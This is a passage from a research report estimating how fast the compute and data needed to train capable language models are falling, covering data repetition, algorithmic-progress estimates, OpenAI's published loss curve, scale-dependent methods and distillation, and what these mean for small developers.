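Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated ones. η (eta) is the value of a repeated token, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as a fresh one). The other letters are constants estimated by training models of 14 million to 600 million parameters.

They found that η falls with every pass, so repetition can add only a limited amount. At twenty fresh tokens per parameter, their estimates imply that endless repetition is worth at most 14 times the original text for a model with 30 million parameters, and 4 times for one with 600 million. Extending the formula to sizes they did not test gives 1.5 times at 7 billion parameters and about 0.5 times at 70 billion. A developer of a very large model could therefore gain little from repetition, however many passes it made.

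Kim and colleagues are more optimistic. Their projections suggest that the saving stays about the same as the amount of text grows. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Qin and colleagues trained no ensembles and tried weaker weight decay. Averaging several models may avoid a limit that applies to a single model. Neither group trained a model from scratch with more than 1.4 billion parameters, so their forecasts for frontier models are long extrapolations.

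Qin and colleagues also tried having a small language model paraphrase the text. This worked better than repeating the original text for the smallest models, but their formula suggests it would do almost nothing for models of 7 billion parameters or more with plenty of text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also uses an outside model to write extra text. As with distillation, some of the savings from these methods come from a model that somebody else paid to train.

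### When the two savings coincide

A method that needs less text also needs less computation, unless it uses more passes, a larger model or more models. In a small example, Mandal and colleagues saved four copies of a model near the end of a single ordinary pass and averaged their predictions, which reduced the error from 3.80 to 3.77 with no extra training. Running all four takes four times as much computation as running one, unless the developer trains one model to imitate them. Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83 percent of the benefit.

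Methods that learn well from limited text can perform poorly when computation is limited. In 2025, a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words, did best on language tasks in BabyLM's 100-million-word track. One estimate was that diffusion models need sixteen times as much compute for pretraining as ordinary language models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that this estimate is too high.

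Saving data comes closest to saving computation in learning by trial and error, where the model produces its own data by attempting tasks and every attempt takes computation. A learner that needed a tenth as many practice games as AlphaStar would have avoided most of the computation. Developers now use trial and error heavily in post-training, so models that learned from fewer attempts would help small and large developers alike.

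### Who is short of text?

Most small developers have more text than they can afford to train on. FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages, contains 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). A common rule for minimizing error with a fixed amount of compute is to train on about twenty tokens per parameter. By that rule, ten million dollars pays for training a model of about 190 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of FineWeb.

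Frontier developers are the ones likely to run short of data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Methods that use spare compute to improve models therefore help most the companies with the most compute, as long as the methods still work at that size.

Some small groups are short of text too. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes the difficulty of training models in isiXhosa, a South African language with no public collection of the kind of speech and writing children encounter. A hospital might have a few million private records, and a university might have idle chips and a small library of specialist papers. For groups like these, extra passes over the data and ensembles could be worth the additional computation.

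Kim and colleagues tested something close to this. They further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The ensemble probably took more computation, since eight models making just three passes each would process 96 billion tokens. It also depended on Meta's pretraining, which no small developer could have paid for.

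## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

By most estimates, better training methods cut the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability by a factor of three to ten each year. These estimates are very uncertain, and some widely quoted figures measure the price of using a finished model, which can fall for other reasons.

### A curve that moves to the left

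If a developer trains a series of models by the same method with increasing amounts of compute, and plots their ability against their training compute, ability rises along a curve. A better method shifts the curve to the left, because every level of ability takes less compute. The size of this shift is the efficiency gain. If the old method needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is fivefold.

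A developer who goes on spending 10²⁵ FLOP benefits too. The new model is as good as one that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by the old method. Researchers call this larger number effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain since a base year × training compute

If methods became three times as efficient each year while frontier training compute kept growing fivefold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year.

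The formula works best if a new method cuts compute by the same factor in runs of every size. If the factor is larger in large runs, the curve moves left and also gets steeper, so no single number describes the gain.

Another difficulty is distillation, which lets a developer get close to a stronger model's ability with far less compute. This looks like a huge gain in efficiency, but according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, distillation does not help a company get past the best model it already has. It therefore helps to separate catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what somebody has already achieved, from frontier progress, the gain that better methods bring to the most capable models. A group that wants to reproduce AGI can rely on catch-up progress, but one that wants to invent it has no stronger model to learn from.

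### How researchers measure the shift

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to train old and new models and compare them. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt popular open-source models and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best of them matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Their study appeared eight years after AlexNet, so the compute needed had halved at least once every eighteen months or so.

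Retraining frontier language models would cost far too much, so most later researchers have worked from records of models that other people trained. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and a measure of ability. Developers often keep secret how much compute they used, and a benchmark stops being useful once most new models get nearly everything right.

Some researchers estimate the rate of progress by drawing lines through these records. They choose a level of ability and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models is the rate of progress. This method is easy to follow, but each line may depend on only a handful of models. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute.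 A line through only these two models would imply that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or by a factor of 5¹² (about 244 million) a year.

Others fit a statistical formula to all the models at once. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for image recognition in 2022 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months, which is a gain of 2.5 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They started from a formula for a model's error like the one Qin and colleagues used, and replaced the numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) with "effective" amounts that grow with time:

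loss = E + A/(N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is the base year. The constants a and b describe how quickly methods get better at using parameters (N) and data (D). A newer model should therefore have a lower loss than an older model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

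Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on passages from Wikipedia and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. About 231 of the models had all the information the formula required. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose among them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of a little under three each year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in training compute over those years improved performance even more than better methods did.

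The interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI's essay reports a later calculation with updated data, which gives 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which better methods change α and β, the constants that determine how quickly error falls as models grow. Some of these predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred version. The records therefore aren't enough to tell whether large and small runs gained equally.

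Progress in trial-and-error learning may have been about as fast. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Florian Dorner of programs that learn to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. The amount of practice the best programs needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task.

### Higher estimates since 2025

Estimates published since then are mostly higher. A 2025 study co-written by the Epoch AI essay's author gave six times a year by its main approach, and ten or twenty by alternative ones. Parker Whitfill objected that the study assumed all companies have equally good methods at any given time, though some are clearly ahead. Whitfill argued that allowing for these differences might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. A separate estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker was three times a year.

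The essay's current guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent confidence interval of twofold to fiftyfold. This is one researcher's judgment, not Epoch AI's official view, and the researcher admits that the guess might have been different on another day.

One reason to estimate a rate higher than threefold a year is that Ho and colleagues counted only pretraining. Tom Davidson and others estimated in 2023 that individual post-training methods usually improved performance by as much as increasing training compute 5- to 30-fold would. Another study found that for early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the gain on difficult science and mathematics questions was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. But these are one-off gains, and nobody knows how often developers will find new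 ones. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that no one has worked out a reliable yearly rate.

There are also reasons for a lower estimate. Companies can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and scores may then rise faster than general ability. In a simple comparison from the essay, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, scored much higher than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Both models used about the same amount of training compute. The scores imply that methods improved by a factor of two to five each year.

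An experiment with small models gives a lower figure still. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $14 of chip time, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models and training procedures reduced it 3.7-fold. These improvements were mostly independent, so multiplying them should roughly give the total, about 44-fold, or a little under two times a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, and such small runs could have missed methods that become useful at larger sizes.

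The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to fit a trend line for each level of ability, covering models released between 2023 and 2025. He used his judgment to weight the levels and got an average gain of about 60 times a year. At that rate, the compute requirement halves every two months. The median gain was 16 times a year.

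Critics suspected that a few inefficient models had driven the result. Each trend line starts at the first model to reach a given capability level, so if that model's developer used far more compute than necessary, an ordinary successor looks like a great advance. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher reported that removing the disputed models lowered the weighted average to 44 times a year but left the median at 16.

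Secret compute figures are harder to deal with. OpenAI's o1 reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 first, plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate for o1. The line for that level therefore starts with Grok 3 and falls too steeply. For the following year, Scher forecast a reduction in compute of about 20 times, lower than the headline figure, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200 times.

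| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | at least 1.6 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | not given |
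| Scher, median | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 | not given |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 60 | not given |
| Author of Epoch AI's essay | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The lowest come from image recognition and pretraining, while the highest include post-training and may include help from stronger models. Someone reproducing an existing model could use all of these methods, so a catch-up rate above three is believable. But the evidence for any rate above ten comes mainly from trend lines fitted to a few models over two or three years.

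### The price of an answer

The cost of an answer is easier to track than the cost of training, because companies publish what they charge for using their models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks. For frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the price of a given score fell between fivefold and tenfold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. After allowing for both, the paper estimates that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year.

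Epoch AI published a higher figure in September 2026. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) looked at five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of a given performance had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. That is a 13-fold fall per year, faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

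Training has not necessarily become 13 times cheaper every year. The cost of an answer depends mostly on the size of the model, the number of tokens it produces and the price of chips. A developer can make each answer cheaper by using more compute to train a smaller model on much more text, which can make it almost as good as a larger one. Developers do this on a large scale because they run their models so often. According to Patel and Han, some frontier models are trained on up to a hundred times as much text as would make the best use of training compute alone.

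A small actor with a copy of an open-weight AGI would benefit directly from a fall in running costs. One that wanted to train its own would benefit less, and mainly by being able to generate artificial text and run trial-and-error practice more cheaply.

### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Outsiders had never had this record before, and he released it partly so that companies could use loss to set shared limits on AI development. OpenAI measured how well each model predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

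To calculate a model's loss, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.6 would have a loss of 0.51.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 percent a year afterwards.

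This might mean that OpenAI has started to find better methods much faster, but a LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements that had built up in the meantime and used the extra computing power it had acquired for a quick series of larger runs. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which would have been long enough for even one of the largest runs, since outsiders usually think those take three or four months.

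gw does not claim that this is definitely right, only that other explanations should have to beat it. It fits the long flat stretch before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If two years of delayed work arrived all at once, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the last few months. On a rough calculation from METR's two lines, that average is about 0.045 a year, only twice the earlier rate.

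Some of the break may also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model can have a higher loss per token without being worse. The sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord also pointed out that recent models have trained on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on code, web pages and other text and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results, which makes this last worry less serious.

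Even a perfect measurement of loss over time could not show how fast efficiency is rising, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. For example, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If GPT-5.5 took a tenth as much pretraining compute, OpenAI's methods became ten times as efficient by this measure, but if it took the same amount, they did not improve. The graph shows dates but not compute, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

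An AI company such as OpenAI could use its own training records to calculate how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Davidson (2026) illustrates the method with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In the example, a company trains a model with its 2026 methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses its records of smaller and larger models from 2025 to work out that the older methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this, and wants the companies to publish the data behind them.

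Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of the difference came from trial-and-error learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a similar graph for Anthropic's models but makes the same point about loss.

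Ivanov tried to measure how much improvement loss doesn't capture. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he compared each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with its base model's loss. At any given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models. So models kept improving substantially even when their pretraining was no better. Closed models may behave differently, but OpenAI's flat stretch is weak evidence that its overall progress had slowed.

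### From $140 million to $1 million

A yearly rate makes it possible to estimate how long a training run would take to come within a small budget. At two dollars per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price of hardware stays fixed and the compute requirement falls by the same factor every year, the wait is:

years = ln(cost now ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

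For a budget of $1 million, the cost has to fall 140-fold, and ln 140 is 4.94.

| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $47 million | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | $14 million | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 60 times | $2.3 million | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The starting price affects the wait less than the rate at which the compute requirement falls. At 25 percent utilisation the run would cost $225 million, which would add about five months to the wait if the requirement fell threefold a year, and less at the higher rates. If chips kept improving by 49 percent a year and rents fell to match, the wait for the run to cost $1 million would shrink from 4.5 years to 3.3 at the lowest rate, and from 2.1 to 1.8 at the middle one.

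This calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady pace, that the small developer can get the new methods, and that those methods save as much in a small run as they did in the larger runs behind the estimate. The cost covers only the final run, not the experiments that lead up to it. If the rate includes gains from distillation, someone else must also have trained the stronger model and made its outputs available.

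GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2022, provides a check on these rates. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, then after four years a model as good as GPT-4 would cost about $350,000 to train at the same rental price. At tenfold a year it would cost about $2,800, and at sixtyfold about $2, which is roughly the cost of training GPT-BERT, the small BabyLM winner. Nobody is known to have come close to GPT-4 for a few dollars, so the sixtyfold rate can't have lasted since 2022, though it may describe some levels of ability for a year or two.

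A calculation that starts from 10²⁶ FLOP also can't be used to estimate when small developers could train AGI, because Grok 4 used five times as much compute and was not AGI. Nobody knows how much compute the first AGI will take, and catch-up progress can start only after someone has built it. If it took 10²⁸ FLOP, the upper end of what the largest runs of late 2026 probably use, the training run would cost about $14 billion at the same rental price. That cost would fall to $10 million in 6.6 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, or in 3.1 years if it fell tenfold.

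## How much of the measured gain can a small developer use?

Those waiting times are based on the assumption that a new method saves a small developer as much as it saves a large one. But some methods save more in larger runs, and better training text may help small models most.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Researchers at Google then invented the Transformer, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Nearly all of today's leading language models are Transformers.

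Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute this change saves. They trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results for each:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can fully predict text. The constant α sets how quickly the remaining, avoidable loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore removes 37 percent of the avoidable loss with LSTMs and 47 percent with Transformers, so a larger compute budget matters more than it used to.

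The steeper curve also means the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version from November 2026 gives 7.9 times at 10¹⁵. If the fitted curves hold for larger runs, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

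Another change also saved more in larger runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that models built this way were trained on too little text, and their correction led to the rule of about twenty tokens of training text per parameter. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3 for a run that costs $10,000 today and about 30 for one that costs $10 million.

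The other improvements they tested were small and about equally useful at every size. For example, a better way of encoding the order of the tokens made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function (the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) made it 1.17 times as efficient. Judging by their separate effects, four such improvements together should have made training 3.43 times as efficient, but they made it only 1.33 times as efficient.

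Gundlach and colleagues estimate that new methods made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The Transformer and the corrected rule account for a factor of about 1,300. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period. They conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones.

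That conclusion depends on what counts as small. At the rental price used earlier, 10¹⁶ FLOP costs about two cents and 1.3 × 10²² costs about $29,000. Even the poorer small developers can now afford runs large enough for the Transformer to have most of its estimated advantage. They can't benefit from methods that start to help only above about 10²⁵ FLOP. Frontier companies may know of several that they haven't published.

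### A long extrapolation

The evidence for these large savings is thin. All the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the first version of the paper extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP to get a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. The revised version puts the total at 3,360-fold, but this ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents is made a quarter larger or smaller. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

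The paper may also understate the effect of scale by assuming that a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, saves a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and another of twentyfold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ on the size of the saving, but in both it grows with compute.

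Curves fitted to such small models don't conclusively show that past progress favoured large training runs, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats them as if they do. A steeper slope for Transformers is plausible, and other researchers had already found one in speech models.

If savings grow with scale, some of the yearly gain in the earlier estimates came from bigger budgets. Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the size of its runs. Its savings over an LSTM would grow with each larger run, so a researcher would record steady progress in algorithms even though the company had used the same one since the switch. A developer whose budget stayed the same would benefit from the switch only once.

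Forethought calculates from the first version's figures that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for runs that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about two dollars' worth of compute. The compute requirement halved every 13 months in the fixed runs, compared with every 7 months for developers who kept up with the frontier. Nearly all of the gain in the fixed runs still came from the Transformer.

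Davidson argues that this matters less when a company compares its methods from one year to the next. In his hypothetical example, a company triples its compute while its new methods give a threefold gain. At the old compute level, the new methods would still give a 2.5-fold gain over the old ones. This is reassuring for a developer slightly behind the leaders, but less so for one with a million dollars, because Grok 4's training run was about 1,100 times larger than the largest run it could afford.

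### Finding new methods with small experiments

A small group that wants to invent AGI could also overlook good methods if they look useless in small-scale tests. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods by adding published improvements to two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. They compared how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss. In the table, a number above 1 means the method made training more efficient, and a number below 1 means it made training less efficient.

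| Method | What it does | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Adds a faster way of using chip memory | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory needed to run the model | 0.67 | 0.93 |
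| Sparse attention | Lets each token draw on only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the methods in the first three rows as useful at any scale and the two attention methods as dependent on compute. Their results support this only weakly. The first group's combined saving fell by about half when the model doubled in size, and neither attention method had become worthwhile at 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention is also a poor test case, because it is meant to speed up a trained model. In its inventor's tests, it cut the time to produce a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

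FlashAttention is free software that helps small developers, although the table doesn't show the benefit. It saves almost no arithmetic, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

For the biggest advances, Sanderson and colleagues rely on other people's results. They estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 when it first appeared. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concludes from the same research that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But the larger of the two original Transformers took only 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and did about as well as a group of older models that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹. The saving was therefore already obvious in a training run that would cost about $50 today, even if it became larger later.

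Davidson also objected that researchers may be able to use small runs to predict what will work in large ones. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

A small training run can also fail to show a gain that appears in a larger one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests Canon layers, a small addition that lets neighbouring tokens exchange information directly. An earlier comparison had found no benefit when training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which costs about $1,700 per run. With better text and at least ten times as many tokens, Transformers with Canon layers did better than those without in every matched comparison. It is unclear whether the longer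 training or the better text made the difference.

One of these later runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $100,000. The result matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size with about a fifteenth of the training. Most of that saving probably has little to do with Canon layers, because companies deliberately train small models for far longer than is efficient, and the new run also used better text. Still, a well-funded small developer could pay for a test of this size, though not for many.

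Large developers can spot better algorithms more easily because the gains are larger at their scale. Forethought points out that if nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, where a well-built one would be 1,000 times as efficient. A small group needs better judgment or more careful statistics to recognise the same idea when it saves only 20 percent.

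### Better text

In Patel and Han's experiments, better text saved a factor of 12, while better models saved a factor of only 3.7. Their 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers could download UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection made by filtering the web with a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

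Small developers can use the full gain from data filtering. They don't have to pay for the filtering, and the benefit clearly appears even in very cheap runs, where it may be greatest. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb a lot of it and still learn from the good parts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper that Forethought cites, claims that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until a developer does best without it.

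Gundlach and colleagues estimate the saving from better text at only about threefold, based on a study of runs between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. This fits the idea that larger runs benefit less, but the studies used different text collections and tests. Patel and Han warn that their result doesn't prove that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work was meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, for example by preventing numbers inside the network from growing out of control. Their experiments were too small to measure its value.

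But the best data isn't free. Frontier companies spend billions of dollars a year, according to Epoch AI, paying experts to write examples and build practice tasks for trial-and-error learning. A small developer has to do without most of this data, or get some of its benefit by training on the outputs of models that learned from it.

### How much comes from the learning algorithm?

Byrnes (2026) gives the most sceptical account of algorithmic progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the corrected rule for balancing training text and parameters, have raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30 percent a year. He allows a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts designs, at most 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested,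 and another two for everything they left out.

Byrnes attributes the rest of the apparent progress to other causes. Engineers write faster code for particular chips, which might save a factor of 20 over a careless first attempt. This saving is limited because no chip can be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Developers have also learned to handle much longer texts, but he does not know how much that contributed. Better data and distillation account for much of the rest. He finds that this account roughly fits the cost of nanochat, a cheap modern equivalent of GPT-2.

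Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in 2025, guessing that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some gains twice. For instance, when a company buys more chips, connecting them may reduce utilisation from 60 percent to 40 percent. If its engineers then raise it back to 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, while an outsider sees only that it has more chips and uses them as well as before.

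Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and wrote his analysis quickly. Amodei's company knows methods that outsiders have never seen, and Amodei may have meant only that progress had recently reached fourfold a year. If mixture-of-experts designs really save a factor of 7 to 20, they alone would account for most or all of the total gain Byrnes allows for. Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 for better models is consistent with his estimate, but their runs were too small to rule out larger savings at scale.

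Algorithms are also hard to separate from data. The tasks that companies now use for trial-and-error learning were of little use for training until researchers had a method for learning from them, and the method requires the tasks. For a small developer, the distinction matters mostly because published algorithms are easy to copy, while private data is not.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than text, which shows only the token that came next. A looser form needs only the teacher's written answers. The developer gives the teacher a large set of problems, throws away the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the good ones token by token.

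DeepSeek used the looser form to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. Its staff prepared about 800,000 examples with R1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes, and used them to train several existing models a little further. Most of these belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME and MATH, which are tests of mathematics, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each:

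| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student performs nearly as well as R1, but it does almost as much arithmetic for each token. Its practical advantage is that it needs far less memory, because R1 stores 671 billion parameters and uses only a small fraction of them for each token. The smallest student still does well on the easier mathematics but scores not far above guessing on the science questions.

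Distillation on this scale costs very little. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on this text once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $1,700 of chip time. Generating the text with R1 takes less than half as much computation.

Trial and error is a worse way to train a small model than distillation. DeepSeek applied it directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which then averaged 58.45 on a set of benchmarks, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). The distilled model of the same size averaged 71.55. In a similar comparison, the French company Mistral found a much smaller difference, 60.71 against 58.91. Distillation probably has the advantage because a model can learn by trial and error only if it sometimes succeeds. A weak model may never solve a hard problem by itself, but it can learn from a teacher's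 solution.

### What distillation saves, and for whom

Distillation saves more training compute on some tests than on others. For the R1 students, Epoch AI finds that it saved several-fold in pretraining compute on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. This gap suggests that the students learned some skills much better than others. Epoch AI guesses that across a broad range of abilities, distillation saves several-fold but less than tenfold.

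The evidence for that guess is indirect. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the small versions do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and a developer can easily distil a model that is good at popular benchmarks and little else. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it learned from could keep the same broad abilities.

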